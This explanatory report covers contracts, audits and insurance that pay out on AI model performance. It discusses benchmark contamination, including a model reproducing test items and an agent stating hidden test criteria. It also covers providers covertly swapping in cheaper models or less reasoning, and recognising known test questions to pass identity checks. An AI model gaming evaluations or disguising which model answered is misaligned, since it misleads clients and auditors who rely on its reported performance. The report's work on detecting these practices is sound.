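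Even a good estimate of performance from unlabelled data can be far too rough to decide a payment. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) present MOVAL, which adjusts the model's confidence separately for each class. In image classification, its estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 3.1 points, but its estimates of recall were off by 15.8, against 19.4 for the best earlier method. At $10,000 a point, an error of that size could cost the vendor the full $100,000 cap. The recall error was 9.5 points on a task with only ten classes, and it might be smaller still for a model that only separates fraud from genuine payments, but the vendor's margin is one point. Li and colleagues also note that estimating performance from unlabelled data requires an assumption about how the new data relate to the old, and they recommend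 checking a small labelled sample after a severe shift.

Some methods fit the bank's data better. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) describes one for models that sort rows of a table into two classes, as a fraud model does. It estimates performance accurately under covariate shift, but the bank cannot tell from unlabelled data whether concept drift is also happening.

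In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) at Mastercard trained a second, more complex model to predict when a fraud model would be wrong. On two of the company's data sets, it detected declining performance better than standard statistical tests did. It typically raises an alert when the estimated share of fraud caught, measured by value, falls below 75% of its normal level, or when estimated false alarms rise by more than 25%. If the bank's model normally caught 80% of fraud by value, the first threshold would be 60%. Such alerts are useful to engineers but far too coarse for a contract that charges for each percentage point.

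The bank should therefore use such estimates only for the early warning, where a mistake costs no more than the price of a check. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) proposes a method that estimates performance during gradual shifts and asks for labels when the estimate becomes too uncertain. Similarly, the bank could wait for an alarm before running the audit of 5,000 unflagged payments, which costs $50,000. It should also run one audit at an unannounced time each year, because these estimates cannot detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

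### When the vendor updates the model

Retraining is the main remedy for drift, but it can introduce new errors. *TRACE* (2026) shows that a retrained model's performance on the original data can change unpredictably, even if the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed. The simplest protection is *version pinning*, in which the contract names an exact model version and the vendor runs only that version until both parties agree to replace it. But a pinned model cannot adapt to new fraud, so the contract also needs an update procedure.

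The vendor could give 30 days' notice of an update, explain what has changed and run the new version on the frozen test set. Solozobov notes that large payment processors commonly run a new model alongside the old one before switching, which would also let the parties compare the two on live payments. The vendor should record which version scored each payment, so that an expert can calculate recall for each version.

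An update can fail on the frozen set even though it catches more current fraud, so the parties should be careful about using that set to decide whether an update passes. Suppose takeovers have doubled and the vendor retrains the model to catch more of them. Recall rises from 84% to 90% on takeovers but falls from 99% to 96% on stolen-number fraud. On the frozen set, which has the old mix, overall recall drops from 96% to 94.8%, and the update fails. On current payments, overall recall rises from 93% to 93.6%, and the bank catches 12 more frauds a quarter. The contract could require the new version to have higher recall than the old one on recent labelled payments and to lose no more than two points of recall on the frozen set. During a sudden wave of fraud, the vendor may need to update the model within days, so the contract could allow the vendor to test the new version after releasing it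 and restore the old one if the new one fails.

Insurance has to account for changes to the model. Armilla's 2024 sample terms excluded updates that change performance, which would penalise a vendor for retraining. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) recommends a "model-version continuity" clause that specifies whether the policy covers losses under a new version. It also suggests that the insurer reassess the risk or revise the premium for major upgrades. For smaller updates, the insurer could continue the cover automatically if the new version passes the agreed tests.

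The vendor cannot always control model updates. The assistant that writes to the bank's cardholders uses another company's foundation model, and Munich Re warns that customers often cannot see when or how such a model changes. It expects companies that build on these models to monitor more closely. When the foundation model changes, Munich Re may pause the guarantee or move the threshold, as described earlier, and it may also reprice the cover. Suppose that the assistant's warranty also has a 95% threshold and pays $10,000 a point each quarter. If the share of correct replies fell from 96% to 93% and the terms stayed the same, the warranty would pay $20,000 a quarter.

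| Munich Re's option | What it would mean here |
|---|---|
| Pause the guarantee | The insurer pays nothing until the model recovers |
| Move the threshold | To keep a one-point margin, the threshold drops to 92%, and the insurer pays nothing at 93% |
| Reprice | The threshold stays at 95%, but the expected payout is now $80,000 a year, so the premium must be higher than that |

Only repricing keeps the original cover, but the premium would exceed the expected payout. The vendor would therefore have little reason to pay it unless the vendor expected performance to fall further. Munich Re could also pause the policy because it expects a large decline that no one has measured yet.

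None of these options changes what the vendor owes the bank. If Munich Re paused the policy while the warranty still promised 95%, the vendor would have to pay the bank $20,000 a quarter itself, and a small company might not be able to. The bank should therefore ask for notice of any change to the vendor's policy, and for the original cover to continue for a fixed period, such as 60 days, so that the vendor has time to move the assistant to another foundation model.

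## Who should hold the test data and run the test?

The bank and its vendor can use a frozen test set or a quarterly sample to determine what the vendor owes only if both trust whoever keeps the cases and runs the model on them. That could be the bank, the vendor, the insurer, or a third party such as audit firm X.

| Holder | What it can see | What it could distort | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
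| Vendor | The bank's cases and labels, and its own model | Training on the test cases; reporting the best of many runs | The vendor, and the bank through the price |
| Bank | Its payments and labels, and the model too if it runs on the bank's servers | Which cases count as fraud, and how quickly staff confirm them | The bank, mostly in staff time |
| Insurer | Whatever the policy entitles it to inspect | How strictly it reads the results once a claim arrives | The policyholder, through the premium |
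| Third party | Both sides' files, unless technical measures hide them | Doubtful cases, in favour of whoever is likely to hire it again | Whoever the contract names |

The vendor is the worst party to hold a frozen test set, even if it doesn't deliberately manipulate the results. Engineers who can see which frauds the model missed will fix those misses, and the score will then rise faster than recall on new fraud. The bank is hard to replace as the source of labels, because its investigators and cardholders produce them, but it doesn't have to choose the sample or calculate the result.

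### How a test set wears out

A test score is a fair estimate only if nobody used the test cases to build or choose the model. Suppose the vendor builds twenty versions, each with a true recall of 95%, and tries them all on the same 2,000 frauds. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will score about 96% by luck. The vendor measured that same figure before signing, so a model with no margin could have produced it.

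The error can grow further if developers use earlier scores to design later versions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competitions, where teams repeatedly submit answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attack needs no skill at prediction. A team submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the vote would score about 61% on those labels and 50% on any others.

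This can happen to honest researchers too. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 test cases and 10,000 features, all of it random noise. The analyst kept the 500 features that best matched the labels in the training set and also seemed to match them in the test set, then scored the finished model on that same test set. The model scored over 63% accuracy, though no model could truly exceed 50%.

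Their remedy, Thresholdout, is software that controls the analyst's access to the test set. If the training and test results roughly agree, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the software reports the test result with random noise added, and it stops reporting results after a set number of such cases. In the simulation this prevented the false finding, but the reported accuracy could still be off by up to four points. That is precise enough to guide the vendor's development but not to decide a payment.

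Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 to 10,000 submissions can multiply it by ten. Under the Ladder, the same increase raises the guaranteed limit on the error by no more than about a quarter.

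These are worst cases. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real photo-rating competition, the Ladder and the ordinary leaderboard gave nearly the same rankings because the teams had overfitted very little. The Ladder's reported score also never falls, so it could help the vendor choose between new versions but could not show that recall had dropped to 93%.

### Leaked benchmarks

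Public test sets, or *benchmarks*, also become less useful when their questions and answers end up in training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four language models on 20 benchmarks. Each model received a few solved examples and a question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same benchmark, along with the correct answers and, in one case, the original typo. It reproduced 96% of the HumanEval programming problems and 85% of the OpenBookQA science questions this way.

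The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first to last of the four models, while two of the others lost 1.5 points or less. This correction is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions without having seen them. Its real ability probably lies between the two figures. But a model may also have seen questions that it never reproduces, and this correction would miss them.

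AI agents show similar signs. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that when researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changed tasks may have been somewhat harder, so these drops are weaker evidence than the paper's result on a task that asked for four-part music in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions for that task, Kimi gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test would check, although the task had never mentioned them.

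Divyansh Singh's *LeakScale* (2026) measured how much a model's score rises when it has seen the test answers. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no public clue to the right one, and trained two copies of a model on the answers to opposite halves. Seeing the answers raised scores by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of task. Rewording the tasks barely reduced the gain, and restructuring them still left 2.80 to 5.60 points. The size of the gain depends on the training, which repeated each answer 32 times, so these figures don't predict the gain for a fraud model. But they suggest that the bank could not refresh a leaked test set just by rewording or reformatting its cases.

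The bank could not count on detecting a leak afterwards. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable. The most likely leak is accidental, because the bank sends confirmed frauds to the vendor for retraining and these could easily include cases from the test set.

### Keeping the test fresh

The simplest protection is to limit how often the vendor can run a formal test and to report only a pass or a fail. Suppose X holds 400 frauds and a version passes if it misses 12 or fewer, the strict standard described earlier. A version with 94% recall then has a 0.4% chance of passing. If the vendor learns only whether each version passed, and testing stops at the first pass, the chance that any of ten such versions passes is at most 4%. With a looser limit of 20 misses, each version has a 23.5% chance, and at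 least one of the ten would pass 93% of the time if their errors were unrelated. However, the strict standard also usually fails a model with 96% recall.

A better protection is a reserve of sealed cases. Each quarter, X could pick 400 of the bank's 2,000 confirmed frauds at random and keep them out of the retraining data. It would open one batch for each formal test, then give it to the vendor for training. The vendor temporarily loses a fifth of its new examples, and X should discard batches older than about a year because criminals will have changed their methods. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, it sees the payments during the test even without the labels, so X should still use each batch only once.

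*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which a trusted third party keeps a benchmark private and runs the evaluations, but the paper argues for publishing test data in a form that models cannot learn from. The bank has no reason to publish its fraud cases, so a sealed reserve is simpler.

The parties don't need to seal live payments if the model scores them before their labels exist and X chooses its sample afterward. The model scores each payment as it happens, and the bank records the score. Labels arrive over the next 90 days. X then draws its sample using unpredictable random numbers, such as the result of a public lottery held after the last label is due. The vendor cannot have trained the model on the labels, because they didn't exist when the model scored the payments, and the bank cannot choose the cases. If X includes every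 confirmed fraud in the test, it needs the draw only for its audit of unflagged payments.

Payments under the contract should therefore depend on live results, and the sealed batches should decide whether an update can go into use.

### Proving what was tested

An expert who examines a result a year later also needs to know that X tested the right model on the right cases. The basic tool is a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single character of the file changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the file. Before a test, the vendor gives X the hash of its model and the bank gives X the hash of the cases. The expert can later recalculate both hashes with very little computation and compare them with the ones X received.

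A matching hash shows that a file has not changed, but not that the vendor's servers used it. *FlashProve-Next* (Liang Song, 2026) lists ways a company that sells access to a language model could secretly save money. It could switch to a cheaper model, as described earlier, reduce the model's numerical precision, or cut off part of the input. Signed records of each request don't solve this because a signed receipt is, in Song's words, "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

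Signed records are still useful against later changes. *OMP Domain Profile* (Adebayo, Apalowo and Makanjuola, 2026) proposes a format for AI insurance in which every decision gets a time-stamped record linked by hashes to the previous one, so that a deleted record leaves a visible gap. The format comes from one company, Veridom, and is not a standard. It appears on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many internet standards, but only as an individual draft with no formal status, and it was due to expire on 7 October 2026.

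The trigger in Veridom's draft would be a poor fit for the bank. It fires when a record shows that the system broke its operator's policy, or when the system's confidence falls below an agreed level. If a fraud model confidently approved a stolen card, the bank would lose money, but neither condition would be met.

A *secure enclave* is a sealed-off part of a computer that even the computer's owner cannot look into. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how an outsider can check an enclave remotely. The processor signs a hash of the code it has loaded and a fresh challenge from the outsider, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues used enclaves to test language models. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to the enclave, the enclave runs the test, and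 the result goes into a public log with hashes of the model, test code and data.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a small language model in an enclave for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. That was about 2.2 times the $2.61 cost on similar processors without an enclave, and about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics chip. They expect that enclaves on graphics chips could bring the extra cost down to about five times. A fraud model is usually far smaller than a language model and can run on ordinary processors, so the bank should expect to pay closer to 2.2 times a base cost that is already small. The parties also have to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves.

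A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need for that trust. It proves mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing any of the private data involved. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to show that a secret model reached a stated score on public test data. Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes. For much smaller models, a system that proves whole generated texts processed 86 to 174 tokens a minute.

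Song's own system reduces the proving work by proving only a random sample of the calculation. At its default settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong on every response and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much proving work.

Fraud models often use XGBoost, a method that combines many simple decision trees and is easier to handle. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that an XGBoost model was trained on a particular data set without revealing either. With a further proof about the data set's contents, the vendor could show that it did not include the sealed frauds. However, the method needs a version of XGBoost with simplified arithmetic, which matched the standard version's accuracy only to within 1% in tests.

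The practical choice for the bank is probably to let X keep a copy of each model version and rerun it. X would feed in the stored payments and check that the model raises the same alarms as those in the log. Numerical differences between computers can change a score slightly, so the contract should allow for them. All of these methods establish which model and data produced a result, but if the bank labelled a fraud as genuine, the result would be wrong even with a perfect proof.

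### Private data and secret models

The bank has to protect its cardholders' data, and the vendor will not want a customer to copy its model. One option is to run the test inside the bank's systems. The vendor supplies the model as a packaged program, X supervises the run, and only totals leave the bank, such as the number of frauds of each type caught and missed. This protects the data well, but the vendor has to trust the bank not to copy or study the program.

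An enclave protects both sides, because neither can read the other's files. But Schnabl's design outputs only a single overall result. If the vendor disputed that result, nobody could tell which frauds the model had missed. The bank's enclave should also produce an encrypted list of the result for each case, which X would open only on appeal.

The parties can also use *escrow*, in which an independent agent holds something and releases it only in agreed circumstances. The vendor would deposit every model version on the day it goes into use, with the software needed to run it. X could use the deposits for a quarterly test or a claim, even if the vendor went out of business. X should run each deposit once when it arrives, because a model that won't run is useless as evidence.

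Escrow doesn't work for the assistant that writes to cardholders, because it runs on another company's foundation model and the vendor has no copy to deposit. Song notes that checking a model by rerunning it requires the model, its full input and the random numbers it used, which customers of such services never have. The bank should instead store the replies and have X grade a sample.

### When the tester also sells the cover

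Armilla performs several of these roles at once. It sells the warranty and insurance described earlier, and it also carries out the assessment that comes before a warranty. Its *Solutions for AI assessment & risk transfer* calls this assessment independent. According to One80's *AI Warranty Coverage* (2024), a guide for insurance brokers, a customer making a claim must supply the data needed to reproduce the problem and access to the version of the model in use. Armilla itself checks the claim and pays the customer.

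Under those terms, the bank would have to provide access to the vendor's model, so it needs the right to do so in its contract with the vendor. It also needs the vendor to keep the faulty version, which may otherwise be gone by the end of the repair period.

A tester that also sells the insurance has a good reason to be strict before the sale. On the 2024 sample terms described earlier, Armilla would earn roughly $25,000 from the assessment and the first year's premium, and could owe up to $240,000. It would lose money on average by passing a model with more than about a one in ten chance of a full claim. An auditor with no money at stake would risk only its reputation. After the sale, Armilla's incentive reverses, because a finding that the model met its target would save it up to $240,000.

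The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which created the AIUC-1 certification standard for AI agents, combines certification with insurance. A bank that relies on such a certificate should ask who ran the tests, who paid for them and whether the same company would judge an insurance claim.

An auditor paid by the vendor has a different conflict, since it could lose next year's contract if it reports a harsh result. The bank and the vendor can reduce this conflict by sharing the fee, fixing it in advance regardless of the result, and appointing X for three years, during which X can be dismissed only if both agree. X should also disclose any other work it does for the vendor or the insurer. The insurer can run its own tests before it sets a premium, while X alone determines whether the trigger was met.

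## How can the parties game a trigger, and what deters them?

Even if audit firm X keeps the test cases secure and does the arithmetic correctly, the parties can still change what X measures. The vendor can build a model that scores well without helping the bank much, or quietly run a cheaper one. The bank influences which payments count as missed fraud, and an insurer can dispute those labels after someone files a claim. The draft clause doesn't forbid most of this, so the payment terms have to make it unprofitable.

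### Tuning the model to the metric

The contract fixes the score at which the model raises an alarm, but the vendor can retrain the model so that more payments reach that score. Suppose the model misses 110 frauds a quarter, so the vendor owes $5,000 under the linear clause. The vendor then retrains the model to raise 12,000 alarms instead of 10,000, which the cap allows. If the 2,000 extra alarms include ten frauds, recall reaches 95% and the vendor owes nothing. The other 1,990 are false alarms, which cost the bank $9,950 at $5 each. If the contract charged the vendor that $5 for each false alarm above the level at signing, the vendor would pay $9,950 to save $5,000, so it would not retrain the model this way.

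A trigger based on the number of frauds caught creates a similar temptation. The vendor gets the same credit for catching a $10 test payment on a stolen card as for catching a $2,500 account takeover, so its engineers will work on whichever is easier to catch.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the general problem in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Tying more pay to a measured task increases effort on it but, if the tasks compete for the worker's time, draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. One of their examples is a teacher who neglects students' curiosity because the teacher's pay depends on test scores, which don't measure it.

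With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best strength of pay on the measured task is:

b = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B2 is the same value for the unmeasured task. The C terms describe how the worker's costs rise with effort, and C12/C22 is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. The numerator is therefore the net value of more measured work. The denominator grows with measurement noise, σ², and with the worker's risk aversion, r, because pay based on a noisy measure depends partly on luck.

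The bank can measure how well the vendor catches fraud that somebody confirms within 90 days, but not how well it catches fraud that no cardholder ever reports. Suppose a week of the vendor's engineering time saves the bank $3,000 when spent on confirmed fraud and $5,000 when spent on unreported fraud. If each extra week on confirmed fraud takes half a week away from unreported fraud, the bank gains $3,000 and loses $2,500. Even ignoring risk, it should then reward that week with $500, not $3,000. If each extra week takes away 0.6 weeks or more, the bank should not tie any payment to recall.

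The linear clause charges the vendor the bank's full loss on each miss beyond the allowance, which is too much if the vendor's engineers are already stretched. The bank could charge less or measure more, as its random audit of unflagged payments does by bringing some unreported fraud into the count. Holmström and Milgrom also recommended giving easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people, so the bank could pay another firm a flat fee to look for unreported fraud.

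### Paying for a model the client cannot see

The vendor of the bank's assistant can also save money by sending some messages to a cheaper model. Velasevic and colleagues study this hidden choice. In their analysis, the client sees only whether each task succeeded and can leave after any task, for reasons the provider doesn't know in advance.

The success rates of 61% and 50% mentioned earlier come from two older Anthropic models on a 50-task programming test. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, cost $27.03 for the whole test, or about 54 cents a task. The cheaper one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cost $8.05, or about 16 cents a task. Under a flat fee, a provider that substituted the cheaper model would keep the difference of 38 cents a task.

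Paying for each success would favour the strong model if the client stayed for an agreed number of tasks and the price were above $3.45 per success. The strong model's 11 extra successes per 100 tasks would then earn more than the extra $38 it costs to run. But if the client leaves after its first success, as it might if it wanted one hard problem solved, the provider receives one payment whichever model it uses. Reaching that success costs an average of 89 cents with the strong model (1/0.61 attempts) and 32 cents with the cheap one (1/0.50 attempts), so the cheap model is more profitable at any price. The strong one would have to succeed at least 3.36 times as often to change this, which is impossible when the cheap one already succeeds half the time.

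Under another design, the client pays a large sum only if every task succeeds. For a fixed number of tasks, this design gives the provider an incentive to use the strong model at the lowest average cost, because a perfect record is the strongest evidence that it did. With these success rates, the strong model is 7.3 times as likely as the cheap one to solve all ten tasks. But if the client leaves after the first failure, the record is always imperfect and the provider is never paid, so it uses the cheap model to limit its losses.

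Velasevic and colleagues prove that the best contract, meaning the one that minimizes the most the client could owe, pays a fixed sum if the *likelihood ratio* is at most 1 when the client leaves, and nothing otherwise. The likelihood ratio, M, is the probability that the cheap model would produce the observed record, divided by the probability that the strong model would. Each success multiplies M by 0.50/0.61, or 0.82, and each failure multiplies it by 0.50/0.39, or 1.28. After 20 tasks, the provider receives the sum if 12 succeeded (M = 0.67) but nothing if 11 did (M = 1.05).

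| Contract | Client leaves after its first | Provider's average profit, strong model | Provider's average profit, cheap model |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 per success | Success | $3.11 | $3.68 |
| A large sum if every task succeeds | Failure | −$1.39 | −$0.32 |
| $20 if M is at most 1 | Success | $11.31 | $9.68 |
| $20 if M is at most 1 | Failure | $6.06 | $4.68 |

Paying for a record that the strong model is more likely to produce encourages the provider to use that model, while paying for any other record discourages it. The client therefore gets the most encouragement from a given maximum payment by paying all of it when M is below 1 and none of it when M is above 1. M depends only on the record, not on why the client left, so the same rule is best however the client decides to leave.

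The fixed sum, B, must be large enough for the least favourable exit rule:

B = the maximum, over all exit rules, of (extra cost of the strong model) / (difference between the two models' chances of earning the payment)

Suppose the client will certainly leave after 20 tasks. The strong model costs $7.59 more than the cheap one and raises the chance of earning the payment from 25% to 63%. The payment must therefore be at least about $20 ($7.59 / 0.38) for the strong model to be worth its extra cost. If the client can leave at any point up to the twentieth task, the payment must be at least that much.

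This contract removes the reason to downgrade, but an honest provider can still go unpaid. After 20 tasks, a provider that used the strong model throughout would receive nothing 37% of the time. The client could also track M and leave while it is above 1, for example after a failed first task, and owe nothing for the work. The parties can protect the provider by raising the cut-off from 1 to 20. As in the betting test described earlier, an honest provider then goes unpaid at most 5% of the time. But the cheap model would also earn the payment more often, so the payment has to be larger.

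The proof also assumes that the provider cares only about payment minus cost and chooses between two options. The contract designed for one cheaper model also deterred the provider from substituting any other Claude model on the same leaderboard, but a simulated example showed that this isn't guaranteed. Calculating the sum requires knowing both models' success rates and costs, and an 11-point gap in success rates on 50 tasks could be partly luck. The paper leaves out competition between providers and assumes that clients have enough bargaining power to set the terms. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few companies come to dominate AI, only customers with market power will be able to negotiate pay for performance.

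If the bank's assistant gives 97% correct replies with the strong model and 93% with the cheap one, M is at most 1 whenever at least 95.3% of the replies are correct. A 95% threshold is therefore close to the best contract for this choice of models.

### Checking which model answered

The bank could also try to detect a substitution directly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the main methods on open models. Earlier researchers had trained classifiers that could tell different models apart by their text about 98% of the time. Such classifiers did no better than chance at telling a model from a compressed copy of itself, which stores its numbers less precisely and costs less to run. Asking a model for its name doesn't work either, because the provider can add a hidden instruction that changes the answer. A statistical comparison of outputs lost its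 power to detect the swap when only a fifth of the outputs came from the compressed copy.

Providers can also recognise well-known test questions and use the real model only for those. Cai and colleagues found that the best software check compares the probability the model gave each word with the probability from a trusted copy. But many providers don't disclose these probabilities, and customers of a secret model have no copy. The researchers prefer a secure enclave on a graphics chip, which cut the number of words generated per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but the provider has to agree to use the enclave.

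Unofficial resellers often seem to substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 model connections sold by three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% correctly through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a failed check is evidence of substitution but not proof. Suing would be hard, because individuals who disclose no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17 services the researchers identified. A bank's vendor has more to lose than an anonymous reseller, so these failure rates are weak evidence about established companies.

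Newer tests are very cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a service 250 times to make a simple choice, such as picking a number or a colour. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the pattern of answers helps identify the model. The test detected most full substitutions among 16 models, at 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. But a change in settings, such as a different hidden instruction, can also make a genuine model fail, so the bank should treat a failure as a reason to investigate and not as a breach.

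A provider can also keep the right model and let it think less. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a decline in Claude Code's performance on complex engineering tasks, which the tool's creator attributed to two design changes that let the model decide how long to think and set its default effort to a middle level. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tests whether customers who pay extra for more thinking receive it by sending the same problem twice in random order, once at the paid level and once at a lower one. If the reseller secretly treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, so the paid level would win seven times in a row less than 1% of the time.

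Under this test, the seller is presumed to be cheating unless the evidence shows otherwise, much as the strict rule requires the vendor to prove that it kept its promise. In a controlled trial, the test certified every honest service and 3.7% of the dishonest ones. Six of seven commercial resellers failed on at least one model. Some gave less effort than the customer paid for, and others raised the effort on cheap requests, which increases the bill when the customer pays by the token. But seven of the 27 models studied could not be certified, so a failure can also mean that extra thinking made too little difference to measure.

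The bank has a simpler check on its own vendor. The vendor's bills for the foundation model should show which model it used and how much, and X could compare them with the assistant's message log.

### Customers who tamper with the index

An insured customer gains from bad results, and some customers have falsified them. *Two Southeastern Colorado Farmers Sentenced to Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Colorado, describes how Patrick Esch, Ed Dean Jagers and others tampered with rain gauges between July 2016 and June 2017. Some of the gauges belonged to a federal weather agency. The group covered gauges with farm equipment, sealed them with silicone and cut their wires, so that the records showed less rain than had fallen. Federal crop insurance then paid out for drought based on the false records.

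According to AgWeb's *Rain Robbers*, this worked because the policy pays if rainfall in a two-month period chosen by the farmer falls below its historical norm, however well the crops grow. The group tampered with at least 16 weather stations and submitted $3.13 million in false claims. Weather service staff watched storms cross the region on radar while the gauges recorded nothing, and the agency that oversees the insurance noticed payouts far above past levels. One participant also became a whistleblower while extorting money from Esch to keep quiet.

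Both men pleaded guilty. Esch was sentenced to two months in prison and Jagers to six. They agreed to pay $3.1 million in restitution and $3.5 million to settle civil claims. In a later audit, *Annual Forage Program and Followup on Pasture, Rangeland, and Forage Program Recommendations*, the Agriculture Department's inspector general recommended quality controls against payments based on tampered gauges. The USDA Risk Management Agency has since changed its source of rainfall data and is reviewing whether to add weather stations. It gives easier access and faster payment as reasons, but more stations would also reduce the gain from tampering with any one gauge.

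People with a stake in an index can sometimes manipulate it by reporting false data, without tampering with a measuring instrument. In 2012, British and American authorities penalised Barclays for submitting false figures to Libor, an interest rate benchmark calculated from the borrowing costs that banks reported.

The bank also supplies the figures that decide its payout, and it has three ways to lower measured recall:

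- It can send the model harder cases, for example by stopping the easy fraud with its own rules first. Reweighting to the agreed mix removes most of that effect.
- It can relabel doubtful payments. When a cardholder disputes a purchase that may have been genuine, the bank's investigators decide whether to call it fraud.
- It can delay a repair. If a new scam has brought the quarter close to the threshold, the bank may wait before blocking it.

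Under the all-or-nothing clause, the vendor owes the full $100,000 once the model has missed 101 of 2,000 frauds, and further misses cost it nothing until the next quarter. Under the linear clause, it keeps paying for each miss until there are 300.

Esch and Jagers left a mismatch between the gauges and the radar, and the bank's records can also be checked against an independent source. Card networks keep their own records of chargebacks, so X could compare the bank's missed frauds with those records each quarter and investigate any payment that the bank called fraud but that has no matching chargeback.

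### When an insurer contests the labels

An insurer that owes money has a reason to re-examine only the frauds the model missed. Suppose the model missed 104 of 2,000 frauds, for a recall of 94.8%. The insurer asks for a second opinion on those 104, and the new investigators reverse 5% of the labels, as might happen in any set of difficult cases. Removing those five misses raises recall to 95.04%, and the insurer owes nothing. If the investigators also reviewed the 1,896 frauds the model caught and reversed 5% of those labels, recall would be 94.79%, almost unchanged from the original figure.

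The contract should therefore require any review to cover the same share of caught frauds as of missed ones. The reviewers shouldn't know whether the model raised an alarm. The contract should also set a deadline for the insurer's objections, since each month of delay lets the insurer keep the money longer.

Insurers need some right to check claims, because nobody else may want to. A fully insured vendor loses nothing by admitting that its model failed. It might even prefer to accept a false claim from the bank, since the insurer pays and the vendor keeps a satisfied customer. If the vendor has to pay part of each claim, it has a reason to check the bank's labels itself.

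### Making a false claim unprofitable

Parametric insurance has a clear advantage against moral hazard. Jamaica's government cannot change the air pressure in a hurricane, and its payout doesn't depend on how much damage the storm does, so it gains the full benefit of every dollar it spends on stronger buildings. The bank would lose this advantage with a fixed payout based on recall, because it can influence the recall figure.

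Suppose the bank buys cover that pays $100,000 whenever recall falls below 95%. Near the end of a quarter, the model has missed 98 of 2,000 frauds. The bank can relabel three genuine payments as missed frauds, which lowers measured recall to 94.96% (101 misses out of 2,003) even though true recall is still above 95%. Or it can delay blocking a new scam and let three real frauds through, losing $1,500 to collect $100,000.

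| Policy terms | Gain from three false labels | Gain from letting three frauds through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed $100,000 | $100,000 | $98,500 |
| Fixed $100,000, minus a $50,000 retention | $50,000 | $48,500 |
| Fixed $100,000, with label audits in one quarter in four and a $400,000 penalty | −$25,000 on average | $98,500 |
| Proven loss beyond the allowance, up to $100,000 | $500 | −$1,000 |
| 80% of that proven loss | $400 | −$1,100 |

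A *retention* is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears. Subtracting a flat retention from a fixed payout only reduces the reward for triggering it. To stop the bank from letting frauds through, the retention would have to cut the payout below $1,500, which would make the policy useless.

A retention works better as a share of the actual loss because the insured party then gains by preventing losses, which is why a vendor insured for only half of what it owes would still retrain its model. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, model an insurer that cannot see how much effort an AI company makes but can set the share of losses it covers. Suppose the bank could spend $4,000 on a rule that prevents $20,000 in losses. If its insurer covers 90% of losses, the rule saves the bank only $2,000, so the bank won't write it. If the insurer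 covers 70%, the rule saves the bank $6,000 and is worth writing. In this example, the insurer should cover less than 80%.

Random audits deter false labels if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain. If X audits a share a of quarters and always finds false labels, cheating loses money when:

a × penalty > (1 − a) × payout

With a payout of $100,000 and a penalty of $400,000, X must audit more than one in five quarters to deter cheating. If the bank only had to return the money, cheating would be profitable on average at any audit rate below 100%. If the audits found only half of the false labels, X would have to audit more than two in five quarters. Courts in some countries also refuse to enforce contractual penalties out of proportion to the harm, so the parties may not be able to rely on a very large one.

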